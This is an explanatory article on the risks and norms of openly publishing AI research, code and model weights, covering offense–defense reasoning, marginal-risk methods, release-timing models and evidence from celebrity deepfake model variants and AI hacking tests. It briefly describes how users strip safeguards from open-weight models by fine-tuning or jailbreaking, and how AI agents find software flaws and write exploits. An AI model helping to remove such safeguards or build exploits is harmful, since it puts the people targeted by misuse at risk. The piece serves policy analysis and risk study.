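# Whether Open Publication of AI Code, Models and Papers Can Remain Socially Acceptable

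## What AI researchers publish and why openness became the norm

Open publication in artificial intelligence (AI) means making a paper, code, data or a trained model available to anyone. AI researchers have long worked this way. They typically post papers online, free to read, before any journal has reviewed them, and often release the code and trained models afterwards. Other researchers check the work, correct it and build on it.

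Much of this work is also dual use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm, and anyone, including swindlers, can download a public file. Researchers, companies and governments now disagree about which kinds of publication they should still accept. Much depends on what someone publishes, because an idea described in a paper is much harder to misuse than a finished program.

### From an idea to a working tool

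Most current AI systems are models, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by having a computer repeatedly adjust its weights in response to examples. A release can include any part of this process. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, lists 17 components, but a coarser division is enough for thinking about misuse.

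| Published item | What it contains | What a user must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The claim that something works, with a rough account of how | Research skill, code, data, computing power for training, time for failed attempts |
| Detailed method | The model's design, training steps and settings | Programming skill or a capable coding program, data, computing power for training |
| Code | The programs that carry out the method | Skill to install and repair them, data, computing power for training |
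| Data | The examples from which a model learns | Storage, code, computing power for training |
| Model weights | The result of the training | Computing power to run the model, moderate technical skill |
| Ready-to-use tool | A model behind an app or website | Often only a phone and a small fee |

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents (models that plan and carry out long computer tasks on their own) could reproduce one stated result from each of 100 papers. The papers came from the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and the agents received each paper along with whatever its authors had released. Even when code, data and weights were all available, the best agent succeeded on only 41% of papers. The best rate was 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when the code was missing. The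 three groups consist of different papers, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of a missing component. The four agents were also mid-range models, and stronger ones would presumably do better in all three groups.

Specialists can often reproduce a paper's results from its text alone. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a sustained effort by Raff, published in 2019, which reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code. Machines can now do more of that work. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave a coding agent four papers and barred it from using the authors' code. In twelve runs the agent matched all 158 results on its lists. However, the agent drew up the lists and set the criteria for a match, and three of the four papers describe well-known methods from 2016 and 2017 that were probably in the underlying model's training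 data. A new and obscure technique would be a harder test. Still, a lack of programming skill is no longer much of a barrier to reproducing a clearly described method.

Downloading a trained model's weights spares the user the largest expense, which is training. Training GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020, reportedly cost over $10 million (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*). Running a large model can still be expensive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) tested it on eight of its newest data-center processors. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that the download is 1.56 terabytes and that the developer recommends 64 or more processors. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how one user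 ran the model on 16 H200s, an older type of processor. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of an H200 at about $32,000 in early 2025, so that user's processors would have cost roughly half a million dollars, before servers and electricity.

Renting such machines by the hour is cheaper, and small models do not need them at all. Solaiman and colleagues cite a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, that already ran on a personal computer in early 2025. Models that fit on smaller machines are less capable, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that runs on a single processor scores 23 points below the top on a widely used index of model ability, while the best open-weight model of any size trails the best closed one by three points. Most people use small models anyway. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*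 (2026), from the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, reports that on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models and data, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads among models of known size, and those above 100 billion for 1%.

Once someone builds an app on top of a model, people no longer need any skill to use it. Ease of use matters as much as the model's strength, because an easy-to-use model is enough for many harmful uses even if it is not strong.

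### Open weights, open source and hosted access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to models, from fully closed, through staged release and several forms of access over the internet, to downloadable and fully open. Public debate tends to reduce these to open or closed.

With hosted access, people use a model through its developer's website, app or programming interface, and the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models work this way. The developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests, close accounts, or fix a fault for every user at once.

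An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is an example. Its license lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement before using it commercially. NVIDIA's description of the model lists its training data as undisclosed.

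The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) requires open-source AI to include the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it, under terms that let everyone use, study, modify and share the system. Olmo, a family of language models from the American institute Ai2, meets this definition. Researchers used its full training data to insert new facts and watch how the model memorized or forgot them, which they could not have done with the weights alone. Such releases are rare. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data information the definition requires, so most of what newspapers call open-source AI is open-weight.

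A company that offers only hosted access to a model can publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. Every download is a complete copy that runs without any contact with the developer, so deleting the original only stops new downloads from that page. Papers and code are just as hard to take back, but someone with a copy of the weights has the finished capability and doesn't need to train the model.

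At that point, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model, and fixes reach only those who choose to install them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can also get around safeguards by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model fails to refuse). Tse and colleagues add that a single person who strips out the safeguards can pass the altered model to everyone else. Hosted access is an imperfect alternative because, as the same document concedes, a hosting company sees little of what its customers do with the output.

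Releasing a model's weights matters more as open-weight models approach the best hosted ones. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed laboratories may have reached those levels sooner with models they kept private, so the true gap is probably somewhat longer.

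### How openness became the default

AI researchers took their habit of publishing openly from two older traditions. One is open science, which holds that researchers should publish papers, data and code so that others can repeat the work. The other is free and open-source software. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) traces it to the Free Software Foundation of 1985, which treated the freedom to run, study, change and share programs as an ethical issue, and to the Open Source Initiative of 1998, which promoted openness simply as the better way to build software.

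Researchers made open publication faster by posting preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, usually on arXiv, a free server at Cornell University. *The Model Openness Framework* credits this free circulation with part of the field's progress, including many improvements to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Researchers also came to defend free access, and the community protested when *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal closed to non-subscribers, was about to launch. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) cite this backlash in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* as evidence of how strong the norm of openness was.

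Publishing code became the norm later, for the more practical reason that readers often cannot reproduce a result from the paper alone. Machine learning results depend on random starting points, how the data was cleaned and dozens of small settings, and a paper rarely records them all. When a reader who has only the paper fails to reproduce its result, they cannot tell whether the claim is false or the paper left out a detail. Contractor and colleagues describe how NeurIPS and CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, came to expect code alongside papers. Some journals also made prompt sharing of data and code a condition of publication.

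AI researchers have never quite matched the ideal of openness in practice. Nearly all AI papers are free to read, but Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few researchers or laboratories always published complete, working systems, often for practical or commercial reasons. The NeurIPS papers of 2025 show a similar pattern. Of the 687 papers that an automated check by Salunkhe and colleagues could verify, 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% lacked the weights, and 13% had no code.

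Self-interest also keeps the custom going. Published code shows what a programmer can do, which helps people who lack a famous employer. Lambert says he helped build Olmo partly because it offered a distinctive career path to someone who was not yet an AI insider. Companies gain in other ways. According to 华尔街见闻, NVIDIA and its rival AMD each posted more than 200 new model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. Many of these models are tuned to the companies' own chips, and Hugging Face's analysts see them as partly a way to show off that hardware. People also defend openness on principle, arguing for example that it helps safety research and disperses power.

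### The harms at issue

Doubts about the norm go back to at least 2018, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, called on the field to rethink its openness, starting with risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern. The Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles from the same year, includes one principle that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all" and another that it is prudent to restrict access when misuse endangers public health or safety.

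Five kinds of misuse dominate the discussion:

- Fraud and impersonation. A caller speaks in a copy of a daughter's voice and asks her parents for money.
- Sexual images made without consent. A pupil feeds a classmate's photograph into an app and gets back a fake nude picture. Solaiman and colleagues note that minors have been both users and victims of such apps.
- Surveillance. A government runs face recognition over street-camera footage to list everyone who attended a protest.
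- Cyberattack. A model searches a company's software for a flaw and writes the program that exploits it.
- Help with biological weapons. A tool for designing proteins helps someone make a toxin or a virus more dangerous.

BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis of the international scientific assessment of the same name, states that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one in seven of the top tools is both. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. These figures describe what is available and do not show that anyone has used such a tool to do harm.

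The same research often has good uses too. Contractor and colleagues give the example of one model design that can recognize faces or find cancer in a mammogram, depending on the images a developer trains it on. A rule against publishing the design would also make it harder to use in medicine.

### Three tests of acceptability

"Socially acceptable" covers three separate questions about a release. The first is peer approval, or whether other researchers consider the release proper and cite and reward it, or condemn it. The second is whether it is tolerated by the websites that host the files, the funders who pay for the work and the wider public, any of whom can penalize a release without a law. The third is legality. Mozilla reports that the United States government debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

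Researchers and the law can accept a technology that the public rejects, as happened with face recognition. Computer-vision researchers published methods for it for years as ordinary academic work, and in most places selling it to the police was lawful. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft nevertheless announced that they would stop offering general-purpose face recognition to law enforcement, as Contractor and colleagues recount. In San Francisco, an ordinance banned city agencies from using it. Withholding work can also draw objections even when it is lawful. OpenAI broke no law in 2019 when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, but many prominent researchers attacked the decision.

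## When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

In the GPT-2 dispute, OpenAI and many of its critics said they wanted to prevent misuse. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Critics replied that anyone determined to do so could train a similar model, and that researchers needed GPT-2 to work on defenses. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) works out what has to be true for each side to be right. It defines the offense–defense balance of a piece of knowledge as whether publishing it does more for people who want to cause harm or for people trying to prevent it. This balance covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out scientific progress, economic growth and the other benefits of openness, so a publication can help attackers more than defenders and still be worth making.

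### What attackers gain

Publication makes no difference to an attacker who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it alone or by getting it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who can build a language model from scratch, while a small-time swindler has no such staff. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the most capable attacker's ability to do without a publication does not show that publishing is harmless, because many other attackers have less talent and computing power.

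To use published work, attackers must also find it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. They need to add much less to a finished app than to a paper. Work meant for defense can help attackers too, since a forger can learn what to avoid from a description of how a detector spots fake text.

Highly skilled attackers can use almost anything but often don't need the help, and unskilled ones need the help but can't use it. The people who gain most from a publication are in between, able to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and where it lies depends on what the researcher publishes:

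- An original idea helps capable groups that could not quite have had it themselves. If only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery, even very strong groups gain from reading about it.
- Code helps less skilled people. Experts could have written it themselves from the paper.
- Model weights help people who have the skill to run a model but not the money to train one.
- A ready-to-use tool extends the zone down to people with hardly any skill at all.

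A release that includes all of these helps several groups at once. Withholding only the code also protects less than it did in 2020, because coding agents like the one Hans and Bilionis tested can now rebuild a method from a clear description.

Ideas are also much harder to control than models. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, describes how OpenAI kept control of GPT-3 by offering only hosted access. But OpenAI had also published papers showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Several Chinese groups then built similar models. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who worried about this, held that nearly all of the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper. Developers may be restricting weights simply because they know how to.

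### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already have the knowledge. A warning is valuable when someone has found one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, but it adds little when the misuse is obvious. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and are the most likely to make the discovery without help.

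Defenders who do learn something new still need a fix. Their chances of finding one depend on how many people will work on the problem, whether the weakness is superficial or fundamental to the system, and whether anyone can detect the attack in time. The fix then has to reach everyone at risk. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing its code once, but flawed door locks across a country have to be replaced one by one.

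Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields on these points and find that software is an unusually favorable case for openness. Programmers can often write a patch for a flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads through automatic updates. Software also has a constant supply of flaws, and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery, so an attacker may well find the same flaw a researcher has found. It is therefore reasonable for researchers to tell the software's maker first and the public soon afterward.

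Publishing research on how to make a dangerous virus may help attackers more than defenders, because scientists may be unable to develop a vaccine or treatment in reasonable time. Publication may help them if they can, but they have failed for decades to develop vaccines against some viruses, such as HIV.

In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. By the researcher's own account, no simple measure short of giving up master keys fully prevented the attack. That remedy would have been very expensive to spread, because it meant changing locks by hand in apartment blocks, offices and hotels around the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but the researcher had followed the normal practice of computer security.

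Publication favors attackers most in nuclear engineering. A uranium centrifuge design published in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not protect their own. Some nuclear knowledge helps defenders, such as the size of the explosion or the danger of fallout, but people can build shelters without knowing how to enrich uranium.

Each field's customs on secrecy roughly match its circumstances. The Manhattan Project was more secretive than locksmiths and influenza researchers, who are more secretive than people who look for software flaws.

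### Why the habits of computer security may not fit AI

AI researchers took most of their arguments about publication from computer security, the field where openness works best. OpenAI described its gradual release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics used security arguments too, saying that attackers would build the model anyway, that secrecy is a weak defense, and that people have to study an attack to stop it. One of two students who rebuilt GPT-2 complained that OpenAI was waiting several months, when researchers often hold back a software flaw for only about one month.

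A team at the University of Washington went further and built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat. Shevlane asked its lead author why the same reasoning would not justify handing out machine guns. The researcher agreed that giving everyone a gun would be wrong, but said that in a world already full of guns, researchers would need them to design better protection. Shevlane replies that this assumes the weapon itself contains clues to a defense. This is often true of software, where the flaw in the code shows the programmer what to repair, but it is not true of guns and may or may not be true of a given AI model.

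Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse differs from attacks on software mainly because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals phoned a company using an artificial copy of a chief executive's voice. They exploited the habit of recognizing people by voice, which is useful, deeply ingrained and can't be removed by a software update. Researchers sometimes propose simply warning the public that text, voices and pictures may be fake. People would then have to check everything they see and hear, and many would start to distrust true information too.

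Automatic detection is a partial answer. A forger who has the detector can run fakes through it and keep only the ones that pass. When Grover's developers tried this, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the developers trained the detector on many of these new examples. Even a good detector can be impractical. To catch cloned voices on the telephone, a company might have to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computing, and accept false alarms about real callers.

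Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases". They reason from examples and offer no measurements, so the size of that fraction is unknown. Their argument is most convincing for fraud and impersonation. It looks weaker for cyberattacks, where AI finds ordinary software flaws that programmers can patch.

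Even there, AI is undermining the practice the argument relies on, which is disclosing software flaws on a schedule. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) says this is safe when attackers don't yet know of the flaw, the maker can patch it before someone else rediscovers it, and attackers need a long time to work out an attack from the published patch. AI agents can now find the same flaw cheaply and independently, and the time from patch to working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

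Landolt and colleagues model what happens when a developer gives attackers and defenders the same improved model on the same day. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for people to install it. At the success rates they assign to Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average. The defender needs about ten weeks to ship the patch, and users take another nine to install it everywhere. A stronger model speeds up both sides' work but not installation, so attackers who finish earlier can have longer to use their exploits. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attacks in the simulation became about a quarter more frequent, and the defenders' total losses hardly changed.

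These success rates are rough, because Landolt and colleagues had a language model play five security experts and estimate each rate from test results. But the point does not depend on the exact numbers, because most of the defenders' delay comes from testing and installing updates, and a better model does little to make people install them sooner.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

The most common defense of a risky publication is that holding it back would be pointless. A doctoral student in Canada told Shevlane that everything they did was going to be "pretty harmful", but carried on because, they said, "If I don't do it, someone else would." A Google researcher argued that China would develop surveillance technology regardless, so Western researchers might as well keep working on it.

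If one group withholds its work, another will often publish something similar anyway. Several groups usually work on the same problem, and two students rebuilt GPT-2 within months. Shevlane and Dafoe nevertheless leave this argument for publishing out of their framework on purpose. They think researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten groups can each produce the same dangerous result, and all ten would prefer that nobody published it. Each expects the other nine to publish and concludes that its own restraint would achieve nothing, so all ten publish. Each is right that its own choice made no difference, even though together they caused all of the harm. A shared rule against publishing would have given all ten what they wanted.

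This reply works among people who could follow a common rule, but not against those who would never accept it, such as a criminal group or a foreign laboratory with other priorities. If such an outsider is about to publish the same thing, the field's restraint only delays publication briefly, and the field loses whatever good its own publication would have done in that time. So anyone who uses this excuse has to specify who the other publisher is, how soon they will publish, and whether their release will be as easy to use. If a laboratory releases a set of weights because "someone else will", but the other publisher is likely to release only a paper a year later, the laboratory gives a finished model and a year's head start to people who would otherwise have had neither.

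AI companies now use a version of this argument in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks that AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, compared the company's own risks with those of competitors' models, in some cases only by implication. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause, but also required the company to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

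For misuse, Williams and colleagues point out that the reasoning holds only if malicious users know about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because different models have different strengths. A company would also have to judge a competitor's model and safeguards correctly from outside, and companies already find it hard to judge their own. If everyone follows such a policy, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

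They compare this to the case of a worker who died of a disease after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can truthfully say that better protection at their own mine would not have saved the worker, but some courts still hold every owner liable.

### Marginal risk and what to compare it with

Much of the debate over open-weight models is now about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do by other means. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made it the center of a method for judging such models. A model that describes a dangerous virus but only repeats what is on Wikipedia has little marginal risk in that respect, even if the text looks alarming.

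Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but without the missing steps they cannot show on their own that open models made anything worse. The gaps also help explain why the debate had been so heated, since people who seemed to disagree about the danger were often answering different parts of the question.

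Kapoor and colleagues also rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They rated the marginal risk from sexual images made without consent as considerable. People could already fake such pictures in Photoshop, but an open image model runs on a laptop or phone and takes little skill to use once it has been tuned to a particular person. The model's developer also has no way to stop people from using it for this.

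The early 2024 verdict on software flaws is less convincing now. It assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. Landolt and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has since observed Mythos Preview carry out a simulated network break-in from start to finish. Mythos Preview is not an open-weight model, but the best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones.

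The answer also depends heavily on the baseline with which the release is compared. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines, a world without modern AI and the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies still share no common baseline. Most established safety-critical industries avoid this difficulty by checking whether the total risk remaining after precautions meets fixed criteria for acceptability.

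When the baseline for judging each release includes earlier releases, a series of harmless-looking releases can add up to a large risk. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 5% over the one before would leave it 63% higher than at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this accumulation, but adds that society can keep marginal risk low by improving its defenses as models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Because nobody can withdraw published weights, a mistaken release becomes part of the baseline and makes the next one look safe.

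A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. In 2019 some people argued that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer. Later models, including Grover, let users specify details such as an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge the whole line of research a paper belongs to. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about open-weight models, which users can fine-tune after release. They want developers to repeat safety tests after any important change to a model and to reserve the strictest checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. They also report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues called for such comparisons.

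Estimating marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen dangers. It can also hide differences between users, because a model may add almost nothing for a state agency that already has something similar but a great deal for a teenager who does not.

### How much a release adds for each group

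*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these differences mathematically. In its scenario, a developer must decide whether to publish the weights of a dual-use AI model. If the developer withholds them, each group looks for a substitute. It might train its own model, steal one, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a rival to publish.

The model assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, written λ (lambda) and measured per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Publishing the weights gives everyone the capability at once, but it changes a group's position only if the group would still have been without a substitute. If the capability is worth q to that group, the release adds on average:

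q·e^(−λt)

The table applies this formula with q = 1 and the rates that Commey uses as a starting point.

| Group | λ per year | Average wait for a substitute | Added after 3 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders at large | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
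| Opportunists, who misuse what is easy to get | near 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

After a year, sophisticated adversaries would have had a 61% chance of finding a substitute anyway, so the release adds only 0.39 for them. It adds 0.50 for defenders, who are slower to find one. The best argument for publishing under this model is that withholding the weights holds defenders back more than the adversaries it is aimed at. But the release adds the most for opportunists, who would rarely have bothered to find a substitute.

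These figures measure access. Estimating harm also requires knowing how much damage each group of attackers does with the capability and how much the defenders prevent, and accounting for the fact that released weights can never be taken back. Half a unit of capability may help a hospital's security team prevent more or less harm than a whole unit helps thousands of petty swindlers cause, and the formula cannot be used to tell which.

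With different inputs, sophisticated adversaries can also gain more than defenders. At the rates in the table, they gain more after one year if the model is at least 29% more useful for attack than for defense. They also gain more if defenders find substitutes quickly. In one of Commey's examples, defenders have a λ of 1.5 and adversaries 0.2, and the release adds 0.22 for the defenders and 0.82 for the adversaries. This might describe a misuse that large platforms have to defend against, since those platforms have the staff to build their own tools.

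Commey counts rivals' releases among the ways of finding a substitute, which quantifies the "someone else will publish" argument. This is the right way to count for one company deciding about one model, because the company wants to know what its own decision will change. It would be wrong for a group of companies considering a joint rule. Suppose rival developers account for half of the rate of 0.95 at which adversaries find substitutes, and all of them agree to hold back. The rate falls to 0.475, and the share of adversaries still without a substitute after a year rises from 39% to 62%. As Shevlane and Dafoe argued, restraint achieves much more when developers share it.

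A weakness of Commey's model is that each group searches independently. But when another developer publishes a strong open-weight model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day. Such models now appear every few months, so the groups may differ more in how soon they can use a substitute than in how soon they obtain one. Commey acknowledges that the model omits these shared events.

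### Whether a head start is long enough

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This helps only if the defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ (mu) per year and the developer waits τ (tau) years before publishing. In Commey's model, the chance that they finish in time is:

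μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries if the developer never publishes. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date. With μ = 2.5, the defenders need a little under five months on average to finish. With λ = 0.95 for the adversaries, the first part is 2.5/3.45, or about 0.72.

For a head start of two weeks, τ is 2/52 and the second part is only 0.12, so the defenders have about a 9% chance of finishing in time. For a full year, the second part is 0.97 and their chance is about 70%. Waiting longer than a year hardly helps, because even an unlimited head start gives them only a 72% chance. Slow defenders facing fast adversaries do much worse. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, a one-year head start works about 11% of the time, and extending it would not noticeably improve their chance. The length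 of a delay is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives unless one also knows how fast the defenders work.

Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for defenders, in the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to its successor Mythos Preview, is about 168 days. In their simulation, this head start lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate release to everyone. When they varied their estimates at random, some head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the models involved. However, they assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer publishes. Commey allows attackers to find a substitute before then, and with the rates above, defenders given 168 days would finish in time in only about 58% of cases. Commey's assumption is more realistic where a comparable model is likely to appear from another source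 within weeks.

### How the best policy depends on the assumptions

Commey presents all of these rates as illustrations, not estimates from data. The full model uses them, along with assumed harms and benefits, to compare four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no restrictions. At the starting values, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediately releasing open weights with safeguards. The exact length means little because the model capped the head start at two years.

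Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones, it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

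Opportunistic misuse had one of the largest effects. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for such misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest quarter. It was best less often when adversaries found substitutes faster, falling from 25.3% to 12.9%. The assumed benefits of openness mattered at least as much as the adversaries' speed. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of combinations when those benefits were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5% when they were in the highest. Two people who agree completely about a model's dangers can therefore disagree about releasing it because they value openness differently.

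The case for release is stronger when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because withholding the weights takes nothing away from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The remaining reasons to withhold them are misuse by others and the risk of irreversible harm. But nobody has measured how many opportunists a public release enables or how much harm they do, which Commey lists among six missing quantities. The others include how long adversaries and defenders take to find a substitute, and how long defenders need to turn access into working protection.

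## What harm open releases have been shown to enable

Nobody has yet made the measurements that Commey's model needs, so the evidence on harm is less direct. Some harms are documented in attacks that had real victims and where investigators know something about the tools. More often there are only tests of what a model can do or what people can do with its help, and much of the remaining evidence consists of forecasts.

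A documented case of misuse is weak evidence that openness made the difference, because people misuse hosted models too. Investigators would have to establish that the attacker used something published, such as downloaded weights, and would have done clearly worse with a hosted model or older tools. In statistics covering many cases, the harm should rise more after a release than similar harm that does not depend on the released item. No published case appears to meet this standard in full, though the evidence on sexual images comes closest. The evidence on each known cyberattack lacks at least one required part, and the main surveys and trials in biology report no attacks.

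### Sexual images of real people

People who want convincing pictures of a particular person often fine-tune an open image model on photographs of that person, and many then share the altered model on a public website. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models that opened in November 2022. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times.

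Not all of the people depicted are famous. More than 1,100 variants also had an Instagram tag, and one of their subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers. Nearly all are women. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted a woman and one a man. Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, all based on two families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,100 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that any of these people had agreed to be depicted.

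It is harder to tell how many of the variants people use for sexual images, because Hawkins and colleagues, for ethical reasons, generated no pictures and inferred the variants' purpose from tags and descriptions. About 15% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% had an explicit one such as "nude". But Civitai forbids sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders have a good reason to avoid those words.

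Openness contributed to the supply of these tools, because nobody outside the developer can make or share such a variant without the original model's weights. The timing of uploads also supports this. When Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in the same month, and by December users were adding almost 2,400 a month. In the sample the researchers checked by hand, 29% of the Flux variants depicted real people, against 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Flux made better pictures than earlier open models and was cheaper to fine-tune, so part of the jump was due to the model's quality.

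The 2,804 uploaders also provide rare evidence about the opportunists in Commey's model. One uploaded 975 variants, but about half uploaded only one. Making a variant takes little time and an ordinary home computer, and using someone else's is even easier.

The evidence linking these tools to victims is weaker. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image) of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced one. Those figures do not separate images made with open models from those made in other ways. One download may lead to thousands of images or none. Kapoor and colleagues judge that open models add considerably to this harm. The evidence about the tools supports that judgment well, but nobody has shown how many additional people the tools have hurt. The count of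 model variants also leaves out those shared privately, and it ends in December 2024.

### How well open-weight models can hack

Governments now test the hacking ability of open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. For each open-weight model, the report identifies the closed model that performed about equally well and gives the time between the two releases.

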